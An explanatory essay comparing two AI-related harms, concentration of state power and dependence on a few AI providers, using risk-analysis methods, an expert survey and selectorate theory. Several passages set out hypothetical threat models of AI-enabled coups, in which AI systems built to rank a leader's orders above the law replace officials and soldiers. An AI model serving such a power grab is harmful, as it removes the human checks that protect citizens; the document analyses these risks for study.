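# AI, concentrated state power and dependence on a few AI providers: estimating the scale and likelihood of each harm

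## What are the two harms, and what do scale and likelihood mean?

Concentration of state power and provider dependency are two harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause or make worse. State power becomes concentrated when control over a state's force, administration and information shifts to fewer people, with weaker checks on them. Provider dependency arises when many organisations rely on a few suppliers of AI models, cloud computing or chips and cannot quickly replace them. People often call both "concentration risk" because in each case many others rely on something that a small number of people or firms hold. But the two harms differ in their causes, the damage they could do and how likely that damage is.

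*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. An AI provider offers access to such models, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's. The models run on servers in data centres. Many companies rent these servers over the internet instead of owning them, which is called cloud computing. A bank that uses an AI model may therefore depend on the model's developer, the cloud company that hosts it and the maker of the chips, but have a contract with only one of them.

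### Concentration of state power

Checks and balances are the ways courts, legislatures, officials and voters limit what a ruler can do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats them as a way to keep a government's goals in line with the people's, because leaders who act against the public's wishes lose office. Leaders can also restrict what citizens say and do, and AI may help those in power more than it helps anyone else.

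Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and that this need spreads power through society. It also limits rulers' power without any constitutional rule, because soldiers can refuse an order and workers can strike. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, and their developers built them to obey one ruler, that ruler would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

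Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates this with a hypothetical case. A popular president announces that AI systems will take over work throughout the executive branch, and demands that the systems put presidential directives first and make only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the president replaces human staff with the new systems anyway, and the judiciary allows it. Control over the administration passes from many officials to one person without military force, and arguably without any single moment at which the president seizes power. The scenario requires AI far more capable than the systems that existed when Forethought published it in April 2025.

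Milder forms of the same shift need much less. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices rather than originating them, lowers their cost and makes it harder to tell who is accountable. Surveillance is its clearest example, since machine learning greatly reduces the labour a state needs to watch a large population. This applies to democracies as well as autocracies. Smaller surveillance staffs could also weaken the informal check that Forethought describes, because there are fewer people who might refuse or leak.

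The weaker checks are an essential part of the definition. A government that merges its tax databases under court supervision has centralised data, but it is still subject to control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentration alone does not establish that a catastrophe will happen, and that anyone who predicts one must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It adds that wide diffusion of AI is not automatically safe either.

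### Provider dependency

British finance is a current example of provider dependency. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, has identified concentration among suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk. Parliament's Treasury Committee has heard evidence that UK firms rely too heavily on a small number of providers. A single bank cannot see the problem because it knows its own suppliers but not how many of its competitors use the same ones. If a widely used model fails, every firm that relies on it is affected at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

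Firms come to depend on a provider because its service is useful, and the dependency exists before anything goes wrong. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), which sets rules on digital resilience for the financial sector, reflects this. Its Article 3(29), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, defines concentration risk in information technology as an exposure to critical providers that creates a degree of dependency on them. The damage comes later, from a provider's "unavailability, failure or other type of shortfall".

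An exposure of this kind can turn into harm in three ways:

- The service fails, for instance because of a software fault or a cyberattack.
- Someone decides to withdraw it, as in the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model from the company Anthropic.
- Someone uses the threat of withdrawal as leverage, to obtain a higher price or a change of policy. The service may never stop in this case, so a record of outages would show nothing.

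Concentration of state power, by contrast, changes who rules as soon as it occurs. Citizens lose the ability to stop the new rulers, even if those rulers do nothing cruel for years.

Market share alone is a poor measure of dependency because it doesn't show how quickly customers could switch providers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate by Tully and colleagues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through APIs, and infers that a failure at these companies could spread to many customers. However, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a work on insurance for AI systems, reports that most developers of AI applications keep a backup with a different provider ready to take over. Replacing a lost service with another model, another provider or human work is called substitution, and a customer who can do it in a minute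 is hardly dependent on its provider. It is harder to know whether the backups would cope if thousands of customers switched to them on the same morning, and the 88% figure doesn't show this either.

### Risk as three questions

To compare harms as different as these, an analyst needs a common way to describe them. Engineers developed one for nuclear reactors and other hazardous technology. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk analysis as an answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x a measure of the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

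R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between a hazard and a risk fits dependence on AI providers well. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk includes the chance that the source will do damage. In their example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone, but the risk is great for someone in a rowboat and small for a passenger on the Queen Elizabeth. Similarly, two hospitals that use the same AI model face the same hazard, but their risks differ if only one has trained its staff to work without the model.

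The scenarios should not overlap, or the analyst will count one event twice. For example, if a government orders a provider to cut off an opposition newspaper, the event is both a withdrawal of service and an abuse of state power, but the analyst should list it only once.

Another difficulty is that no list of scenarios is complete. Critics of an early reactor study said they worried less about the accidents in it than about those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category, "other", and asking what probability it deserves. The fact that no such scenario has occurred yet is always some evidence about that probability, but the evidence is weak when a technology is only a few years old.

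Scale and likelihood correspond to x and p in the triplet. Analysts sometimes combine them into an expected harm, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its scale, or into an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that harm will reach or exceed each level. Both methods require sound estimates of scale and likelihood first.

### Scale

Scale is how much harm an event would cause if it happened. It has four components: how many people are affected, how severely each is affected, how long the harm lasts, and how reversible it is. Kaplan and Garrick also treat damage as having more than one dimension, such as lives lost and property lost.

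The number of people and the duration are the easiest to combine. If two million people lose a service for three days, the loss is six million person-days. But this total means little without the severity for each person, because losing a shopping assistant is a nuisance, whereas people would die if the system for emergency calls stopped working.

Duration should measure how long the harm lasts, not how long the event that caused it lasts. An AI service in a hospital might fail for only an hour but cause a patient's death, which is permanent. Reversibility is a separate measure of whether people can undo the harm and what that would take. A bad law may stay in force for ten years even though legislators could repeal it at any time. A ruler who has held power for only six months may already have disabled the courts, elections and army units that could have removed him.

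This last component matters especially for state power, because the harm weakens the same checks that are needed to reverse it. Forethought suggests that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup (an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that depends on AI capabilities) could in the worst case stay in power indefinitely. A situation this hard to reverse is usually called lock-in. After a provider fails, by contrast, the courts, the government and the other providers can normally still help repair the damage.

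### Likelihood

A likelihood is the probability that a defined event will happen within a stated period and under stated conditions. Two people who expect very different futures could both accept that "there is a 10% chance that AI will concentrate power", because the sentence includes no test for whether the event has happened, no date, and no assumptions about what governments do in the meantime.

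The harm from concentrated state power is harder to define as an event than the harm from dependence on a few providers. A provider outage has a start, an end and a share of requests that failed. A coup has a date, but someone must still judge whether it depended on AI. Democratic backsliding, the gradual removal of checks on power by leaders who came to office legally, has no date, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as a given fall on a published index of democracy.

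*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on AI risks. Over three rounds, the experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. Their mean probability of catastrophic harm for "power centralization" was 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). This estimate gives both a scale and a likelihood, and its meaning depends heavily on the wording.

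- **Event:** harm on the scale of, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms, across a whole civilisation.
- **Period:** late 2025 to late 2030.
- **Conditions:** organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no measures specific to AI.

With pragmatic, cost-effective measures in place, the estimate falls to 11%. Both estimates are conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities of an event given that something else is true, so both can be correct. Saeri and colleagues described those measures briefly, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

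The event in the survey is also broader than concentration of state power. The survey described it as the concentration of power and resources within "certain entities or groups", especially those that own powerful AI or have access to it, and the resulting inequality. Companies that grow very rich would count, so the 18% is not the probability of a coup or of any other event that concerns the state alone.

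The 18% is also not a measure of how often such things happen. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which they calibrate with a lottery: a probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing a number up to 632 from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. Provider outages recur, so analysts can count them and estimate a frequency. A first AI-enabled coup has no past cases to count, so analysts can only give a probability in the sense of belief. Kaplan and Garrick hold that probability is meant for situations like this, where data are lacking.

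### From one year to many

Estimates often refer to different periods. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an engineering textbook, notes that analysts generally express probability per unit of time, for example per year, while a constitution or a data centre has to last for decades. The conversion takes two steps. If an event has probability p in any one year, the chance that it does not occur that year is 1 − p, and the chance that it does not occur in n years running is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that it occurs at least once is what remains:

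P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 20, the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Multiplying p by n gives 0.2, which is the expected number of events rather than the chance of at least one. In *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) uses the same arithmetic to calculate that a house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage.

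The formula assumes that the yearly risk is constant and that the years are independent. These are reasonable starting assumptions for floods. USGS's *Floods* states the assumption of independence, though the agency also warns that new buildings, dams and a changing climate can alter the yearly risk. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. Capabilities and adoption change from year to year. If a risk starts at 0.2% and doubles annually, the total over five years is about 6%, compared with 1% if it stays at 0.2%. Events also affect one another. A severe outage may prompt customers to arrange backups, which makes the next one less harmful or less likely, and a failed coup may lead to reforms or to a purge.

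Reversing the formula converts the 18% that Saeri and colleagues report for five years into about 3.9% a year. Applying the formula to that annual rate gives 55% over 20 years. This 20-year figure has little to support it, because the experts gave their views on a period that ends in 2030. They may well think the danger will be much greater after that, or that governments will have brought it under control.

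Uncertainty about the annual rate can cause a subtler error. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a kind of coup is impossible and that it has a 20% chance of occurring each year. The chance of a coup over 20 years is then about 49%, because in half of the cases it never happens. Applying the formula to the average rate of 10% a year gives 88% instead. The formula treats the years as independent, but they are not, because each year without a coup is some evidence that this kind of coup is impossible.

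## What goes wrong when scale and likelihood are merged into one rating?

The simplest way to merge scale and likelihood is to multiply them for each outcome and add up the results, which gives the expected harm:

E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

*Rediscovering Risk*, a short account of decision theory with examples from insurance, uses the same formula for the expected value of a gamble, with money in place of harm.

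### Equal expected harm, different preparation

Suppose that in the coming year a town has a 50% chance of a river flood that would leave 200 people homeless and a 1% chance of a dam failure that would leave 10,000 homeless. The expected number of people made homeless is 100 in both cases (0.5 × 200 and 0.01 × 10,000).

The town still needs to prepare for them differently. A shelter with 200 beds would house everyone after a river flood, cutting the expected number of people without shelter from 100 to zero. After a dam failure it would leave 9,800 people outside, cutting the expected number only from 100 to 98. Similarly, if the town sets aside enough money each year to rehouse 100 people, the fund will on average cover rehousing after river floods, but it would take a century to save enough for one dam failure, which could happen in the first year. For the dam, it makes more sense to strengthen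 the wall, plan an evacuation and agree with the national government beforehand on who will pay.

The town will also probably learn whether its flood plans work sooner than whether its dam-failure plans do. If the risks stay constant and the years are independent, the river has a 99.9% chance of flooding at least once in ten years, while the dam has just under a 10% chance of failing.

Expected harm is most useful to someone who faces many similar and independent risks. An insurer with 100,000 house policies can base its prices on the average loss because unusually high and low losses largely cancel out. A country has only one constitution, so it can't rely on losses averaging out in this way.

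Economists often replace each outcome x with its value u(x) to the people concerned, which gives expected utility. A large loss can then count for more than its size alone would suggest. For instance, neighbours might take in 200 homeless people but not 10,000, which would make the dam failure more than 50 times as bad as the river flood. But expected utility is still a single number, which doesn't show whether the danger is common and small or rare and large.

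### Exceedance curves

An exceedance curve avoids this loss of information because it keeps a separate probability for each level of harm. To build one, an analyst lists the outcomes from worst to least bad and keeps a running total of their probabilities.

The following invented figures describe a group of hospitals that all use one AI service to schedule treatment. The scale of the harm is the number of patients whose treatment is delayed in a year.

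| Patients affected | Probability of this outcome | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 100 | 25% | 40% |
| 500 | 10% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |

The first and last columns are the points of the curve. They show that an emergency team able to handle 500 patients would be too small in 5% of years. The expected harm is 25 + 50 + 80 + 100 = 255 patients, which matches none of the five outcomes. The worst outcome contributes 100 of the 255, although it has only a 1% chance.

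Expected harm is also the area under the curve. The probability is 40% for the first 100 patients, 15% for the next 400, 5% for the next 1,500 and 1% for the last 8,000, so the expected harm is 40 + 60 + 75 + 80 = 255 patients. Very different curves can have the same expected harm, as those for the river flood and the dam failure do. The flood's curve stays at 50% up to 200 people and then drops to zero, while the dam failure's stays at 1% up to 10,000. The curves cross at 200 people, so which danger is worse depends on the level of harm the town most wants to avoid. If one curve were higher at every level, the town could rank the dangers without making this choice.

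An exceedance curve requires a single measure of harm for its horizontal axis. Provider outages have fairly natural measures, such as patients affected or hours of service lost. Concentration of state power doesn't, because its severity and reversibility matter as much as the number of people affected. An analyst could count the years that people live under a government without effective checks, but this would treat ten years under an inactive autocrat the same as ten years under a murderous one.

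### Risk matrices

Many organisations skip the calculation and use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. They place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour is the risk's rating. According to Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, matrices are popular in fields from terrorism analysis to highway construction, and national and international standards have encouraged their use, but little research has tested whether they improve decisions.

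A simple matrix might look like this:

| Likelihood | Fewer than 1,000 people | 1,000 to 10,000 people | More than 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 10% to 50% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Below 10% | Green | Green | Yellow |

One fault Cox identifies is that very different risks can receive the same rating. In the middle cell, a 10% chance of harming 1,000 people (an expected harm of 100) and a 50% chance of harming 10,000 (an expected harm of 5,000) are both yellow. The town's river flood and dam failure are both green, so the matrix does not show that they need different preparation. Talbot (2018) summarises Cox's finding that matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards.

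Matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. A 55% chance of harming 1,100 people is red on this grid, with an expected harm of 605 people. A 9% chance of harming 9,500 people is green, although its expected harm is 855. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats a real example from Cox, in which the matrix in a US military standard reverses the order of two fuel-leak hazards.

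This happens because risks with equal expected harm lie on a curve, with likelihood falling as scale rises, while the borders between a matrix's cells are straight lines. Some borders will therefore always cut across the curves. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains in plain language the conditions that Cox derived for a matrix to agree with the underlying numbers. The weakest condition is that every red risk must have a greater expected harm than every green one.

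So a red cell can never share an edge with a green cell. If they met at a likelihood of 10% and both covered 1,000 to 10,000 people, a red risk just over 10% could have an expected harm of about 100, and a green risk just under 10% could have almost 1,000. A band of yellow between red and green is necessary but not sufficient, since the grid above has one and still puts an expected harm of 605 in red and one of 855 in green.

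Cox found that errors are worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more frequent hazards are less severe. A risk matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Comparing provider dependency with concentrated state power is close to this case, because short outages are common, while a lasting seizure of a state would be rare and far more serious.

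Talbot, a practitioner, accepts most of these criticisms of matrices but thinks they don't reflect how people use the tool. In his view, a matrix keeps a workshop on track and directs managers' attention to the highest priorities. He compares the mathematical critiques to laboratory tests of a drug's lethal dose, which don't reflect how patients take it. His defence is reasonable when a matrix aids discussion among people who know the details behind each entry, but much weaker when the decision-maker sees only the colour.

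### How judgements of scale and likelihood affect each other

Both the formula and the matrix require someone to estimate scale and likelihood separately. Experiments suggest that people find this difficult, even when they have all the information they need.

*Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) tested whether the severity of an event changes how likely people think it is. Participants had an unambiguous, objective representation of the probability, so they did not have to rely on memory or news reports. They still judged a controllable event more likely when its outcome was extremely bad than when it was closer to neutral.

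This need not be a simple mistake. Harris and colleagues argue that it happens because, when people can still act on an estimate, setting it too low may do more harm than setting it too high. Suppose an adviser thinks the true probability of a disaster is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20%. If errors in both directions are equally harmful, her best single estimate is 10%. If an underestimate is three times as harmful as an overestimate of the same size, her best estimate is 15%, because she thinks there is a 75% chance that the true probability is no higher than that.

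If an expert thinks a disaster has a 10% chance of happening but reports 15% because it would be so severe, the higher figure may be a sensible warning, but it is no longer her best judgement of the probability. If someone else then multiplies it by the scale of the disaster, severity counts twice and the expected harm comes out 50% too high. Experts who warn about a permanent loss of democracy usually hope that someone will prevent it, so they may raise their estimates in the same way.

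Strong feelings about an outcome can also make people less sensitive to its probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked participants to choose between $50 in cash and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most participants (70%) chose the cash when both prizes were certain, but 65% chose the kiss when each prize had a 1% chance.

In another of their experiments, participants said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful electric shock. For the $20 loss, the median payment was $1 when the probability was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The probability rose 99-fold in both cases, but the median payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half.

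Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that fear leads people to neglect probabilities and exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures, and that governments overreact as a result. Their argument would apply to a vivid scenario such as a military coup, though it doesn't show that any particular estimate is too high.

Other researchers doubt that emotion is the cause. *Valuing Money and Things* proposes that people can easily combine a sum of money with a probability because both are numbers, whereas a kiss or a holiday has no number to multiply. If so, even a dull non-monetary outcome would make people less sensitive to probability. The same would apply to the loss of a free press, which has no obvious number either, even among people who aren't frightened by the thought of it.

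The shocks in Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment were hypothetical. *A shocking experiment* (2007) used real ones and asked participants to make a series of choices between lotteries. It was not an exact replication, but its results fit poorly with the idea that dread has a special effect. Participants distorted probabilities about as much as people do in studies of monetary losses. The researchers measured the distortion with a formula that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992, in which a person treats a probability p as if it were

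w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at about 0.69 for losses. With this value, people treat a 1% chance as if it were about 4%, and a 50% chance as if it were about 45%. A resident of the town who weighed probabilities this way would consider the dam failure more than four times as bad as the river flood, although the expected harm is equal. A single rating of how serious a risk seems may contain this distortion, and a reader can't remove it.

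### The expert survey

The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it asked for a range of outcomes instead of one rating. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The results appeared in June 2026.

For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of severity. They did this twice, once for business as usual and once with pragmatic measures in place. A detailed rubric defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, four of which are especially relevant here:

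| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Brief local disruption at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | City-wide power cut | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Hospitals unable to function | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
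| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | Nationwide internet blackout | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Several countries without power | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Saeri and colleagues report both a mean severity and the average probability that experts gave to the catastrophic level. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity:

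| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

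Power centralization and false information have almost the same mean severity, but the probability of catastrophe is about 40% higher for power centralization. The means are close because the experts expected false information to do slightly more harm in cases short of catastrophe. If the mean is the average of the level numbers weighted by their probabilities, the average level in those cases is about 3.2 for false information and 3.1 for power centralization. Someone who saw only the means would conclude that the two risks were interchangeable. The difference in probability is uncertain, however, because the intervals overlap and partly different groups of experts rated the two risks.

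Mean severity is a poorer summary than expected harm because the levels are not equally spaced. In dollars, each level is roughly 100 times larger than the one below it, but the mean counts every step as one point. An expert who is certain that a risk will cause substantial harm gives it a mean severity of 3, and so does an expert who thinks that negligible and catastrophic harm are equally likely. Yet the first expert's expected loss is at most $100 million, while the second's is at least $50 billion.

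The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most, which produced a different ranking. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5% of the experts, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have chosen salient risks from outside their own field, or may have cared about things the rubric didn't cover.

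With pragmatic measures, the estimate for power centralization fell seven percentage points, from 18% to 11%, compared with about ten points for competitive dynamics. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, so the process reinforces itself. The study had no question about which measures would work, so the drop reflects a general belief that something would help.

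### How far to trust the 18%

The experts were largely self-selected. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people by email or through other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others joined through a public form or professional networks. Participants then chose which risks they knew enough about to rate. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, with 80 for power centralization and 71 for false information. People who study a danger may do so because they already worry about it, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this could have raised the estimates.

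Knowing a subject is also different from being good at forecasting. Earlier research found that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Participants in forecasting tournaments gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a probability of only 0.01% to 0.35%, but the tournaments defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That margin is wide enough for an estimate of 18% to count as consistent with one of 1.8%.

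The rubric's categories are a more serious problem for anyone interested in state power, because they put authoritarian lock-in at the same level as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths. A large economy could recover from a $100 billion loss within a few years, but lock-in is by definition very hard to reverse. Two experts could both give catastrophe an 18% probability while one was thinking of a stock market crash and the other of a permanent dictatorship.

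The rubric also classes an authoritarian takeover as severe, not catastrophic. A coup that ended democracy in one country could therefore fall outside the 18%, unless the expert expected it to last or to create a total surveillance state, which the rubric's privacy column classes as catastrophic.

Finally, the estimates for different risks can't simply be combined. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. If 18 such risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they never asked for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. For example, an AI-assisted cyberattack that helped a general seize power could count under several of the risks.

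### What "power centralization" includes

The survey took its 24 risks from a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications and sorted most of them into 24 groups. Each of these went into the single group that seemed most relevant, even if it could have fitted several.

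The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* has no group of risks devoted to dependence on AI providers. Its "overreliance and unsafe use" group sounds similar but concerns people who trust AI systems too much. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers systems that perform unreliably, but not how many customers share a supplier.

The repository's compilers placed provider dependency under power centralization instead. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the database, lists 46 entries in that group. *Market concentration and single points of failure* warns that a fault in a widely used model could disrupt finance, healthcare and other critical sectors. *Market Concentration and Infrastructure Dependencies* describes technical failures, cyberattacks or company decisions that interrupt hospitals, banks and transport at the same time. Both entries describe provider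 dependency, and neither kind of disruption requires a change in who controls the state.

Both entries begin with the same cause, a market that a few companies dominate, so grouping them has some logic. But the harms in the group have very different consequences.

It also leaves out part of the harm from concentrated state power. The repository has a separate group for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, so a government's use of AI to watch its opponents could belong there. An expert who followed the categories strictly might have excluded it from power centralization.

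The experts in the survey saw the name and description of each group, not the individual entries. The description of power centralization doesn't cover service failures, so some experts may have included the collapse of a major provider and others may not have thought of it. Saeri and colleagues publish five comments on this risk. Two explain severity ratings, and both are about companies. In one, the expert cites the growing share of the ten largest firms in the S&P 500 stock index, and in the other, the expert predicts that dominant AI companies will drive start-ups out of business. In a third comment, about top concerns, the expert imagines AI companies selling data to a government that uses it for surveillance.

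For these reasons, the 18% can't be assigned to either harm or soundly divided between them. Suppose every expert had counted any catastrophic seizure of state power, provider failure or extreme concentration of wealth. The probability of each event could then be anywhere from zero to 18%, because the probability of at least one of them can't be lower than the probability of any one. If some experts left out one of the events, as the description allowed, the probability of that event could exceed 18%.

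## How could AI concentrate power in the hands of those who run a state?

The informal check on power described earlier is that rulers need soldiers, officials and workers. They also need taxpayers to fund the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence may do more than elections to keep states in line with what people want. AI could weaken this check by doing the work that people do now, or by making it easier to find and punish those who refuse to cooperate.

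Rulers who depend on their people also have a reason to invest in them. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the spread of public education and political rights to states' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in education and the rule of law and became democracies about two generations later.

### How many people a ruler has to satisfy

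Selectorate theory describes how this dependence shapes what rulers do. It assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the selectorate as everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the leader's essential supporters, and the winning coalition as those members of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in power. In the United States in 1992, Bill Clinton's winning coalition was roughly the 43% of voters who chose him. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but he needed the support of only the Republican Guard and his own clan.

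A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts, official posts and permission to take bribes, or with public goods, such as health care and the rule of law, which benefit everyone. Which is cheaper depends on the size of the coalition whose support the ruler needs. Suppose a ruler has $100 million, and spending it on hospitals would be worth $500 to each person in the country. If the ruler needs only 1,000 supporters, the same money would give each of them $100,000, so they would prefer the cash. If the ruler needs a million supporters, each would get only $100 in cash, so they would prefer the hospitals. Cash and hospitals are equally attractive at 200,000 supporters.

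The size of the selectorate matters because supporters who help a rival take power can't be sure that the rival will keep them. If the rival needs W supporters and can choose them from a selectorate of S people, each person's chance of a place is about W/S. In a simplified version of the theory with only cash rewards, a rival with a budget B would pay each supporter B/W, so someone who defects can expect

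(W/S) × (B/W) = B/S

The current ruler has to match this amount for each of W supporters, which costs B × W/S in total. With a selectorate of two million and a coalition of one million, that is half the budget. With a coalition of 1,000, it is 0.05%, and the ruler can keep almost everything else. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this a norm of loyalty, in which an autocrat's supporters stay loyal because they are easy to replace.

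The theory implies that bad policy can help an autocrat stay in power. Among leaders with small coalitions, those whose countries had the largest black markets in foreign currency had a 10% chance of staying in office for at least 19 years, while those who delivered peace and rapid growth had the same chance of staying at least 13.5 years. The pattern was reversed for leaders with large coalitions, who had a 10% chance of staying at least 8 years with large black markets and at least 12.5 years with peace and growth.

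Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the theory with Leopold II, who ruled two countries at once. As king of Belgium he needed the support of an elected government, and he backed public works, workers' right to strike and laws to protect women and children. In the Congo Free State, which he owned personally, he relied on a private army of fewer than 20,000 men and about 400 European officers in a country of tens of millions. His agents used forced labour to extract ivory and rubber, and as many as 10 million people may have died. The comparison holds the ruler's character constant, but racism, distance and the lack of a free press in the Congo would also have made abuse easier.

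Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed selectorate theory, call their measures of coalition size crude, and other political scientists have argued that some of the theory's predictions depend on particular modelling choices. A test within one country avoids some of the problems of comparing very different states. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that districts with small winning coalitions received more private benefits, such as maize vouchers, while those with large ones had better access to health care and electricity. They also counted road construction as a private benefit, which is debatable.

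The theory suggests that AI could help a ruler in two ways. It could shrink the winning coalition, because a machine that does a soldier's job doesn't need a share of the rewards. It could also make the remaining supporters easier to replace. Soviet leaders could dismiss a disloyal official because almost any citizen could take the job. AI that could do the job would also make an official easy to replace, even if the official stayed in post.

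AI might also make governments better at providing public goods. *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons* argues that a large winning coalition isn't enough to secure public goods, because many of them require a state that can plan and carry out complicated policies. AI could therefore give a ruler the means to run excellent hospitals but remove the political reason to do so.

### Replacing people with AI that obeys the leader

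In the case described earlier, a president replaces civil servants in the executive branch with obedient AI. Forethought describes a similar case in the armed forces, in which a government that feels threatened by a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

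Replacing officials with AI removes a check on power only if the AI can do whole jobs, because an official who uses AI to draft letters can still refuse to send them. The government must also have put the systems into widespread use, and the systems must rank the leader's instructions above the law at least some of the time. "Loyalty" here means only that ranking.

Forethought expects many people to press for AI systems that obey the law, so it doesn't expect the systems to be loyal to leaders by default. But a head of state has real authority, and the law isn't always clear. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may both claim to be acting legally. A soldier who has followed the news for months can form an opinion about who is right, but a machine may have only the information its commander gives it. Forethought notes that armed forces have so far made human operators responsible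 for the legality of what their AI systems do. Without those operators, a government must choose between machines that always obey and machines that sometimes overrule their commanders, and it may not trust the second kind.

The best reason to doubt this will happen soon is that institutions adopt new technology slowly. A ministry has to buy the systems, test them, connect them to old databases and decide who is liable for mistakes, often against the wishes of its staff. If adoption takes 15 years and elections are every four, voters have at least three chances to stop it.

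Forethought accepts that full automation will take time and that armed forces will be cautious. But it argues that competition between states, or an emergency, could lead to hasty deployment, and that a leader may not need to automate much. In 1967, for example, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. However, small groups succeed only when the rest of the army doesn't intervene, perhaps because it is afraid, confused or sympathetic. A leader with a few automated units would still need the human soldiers not to intervene.

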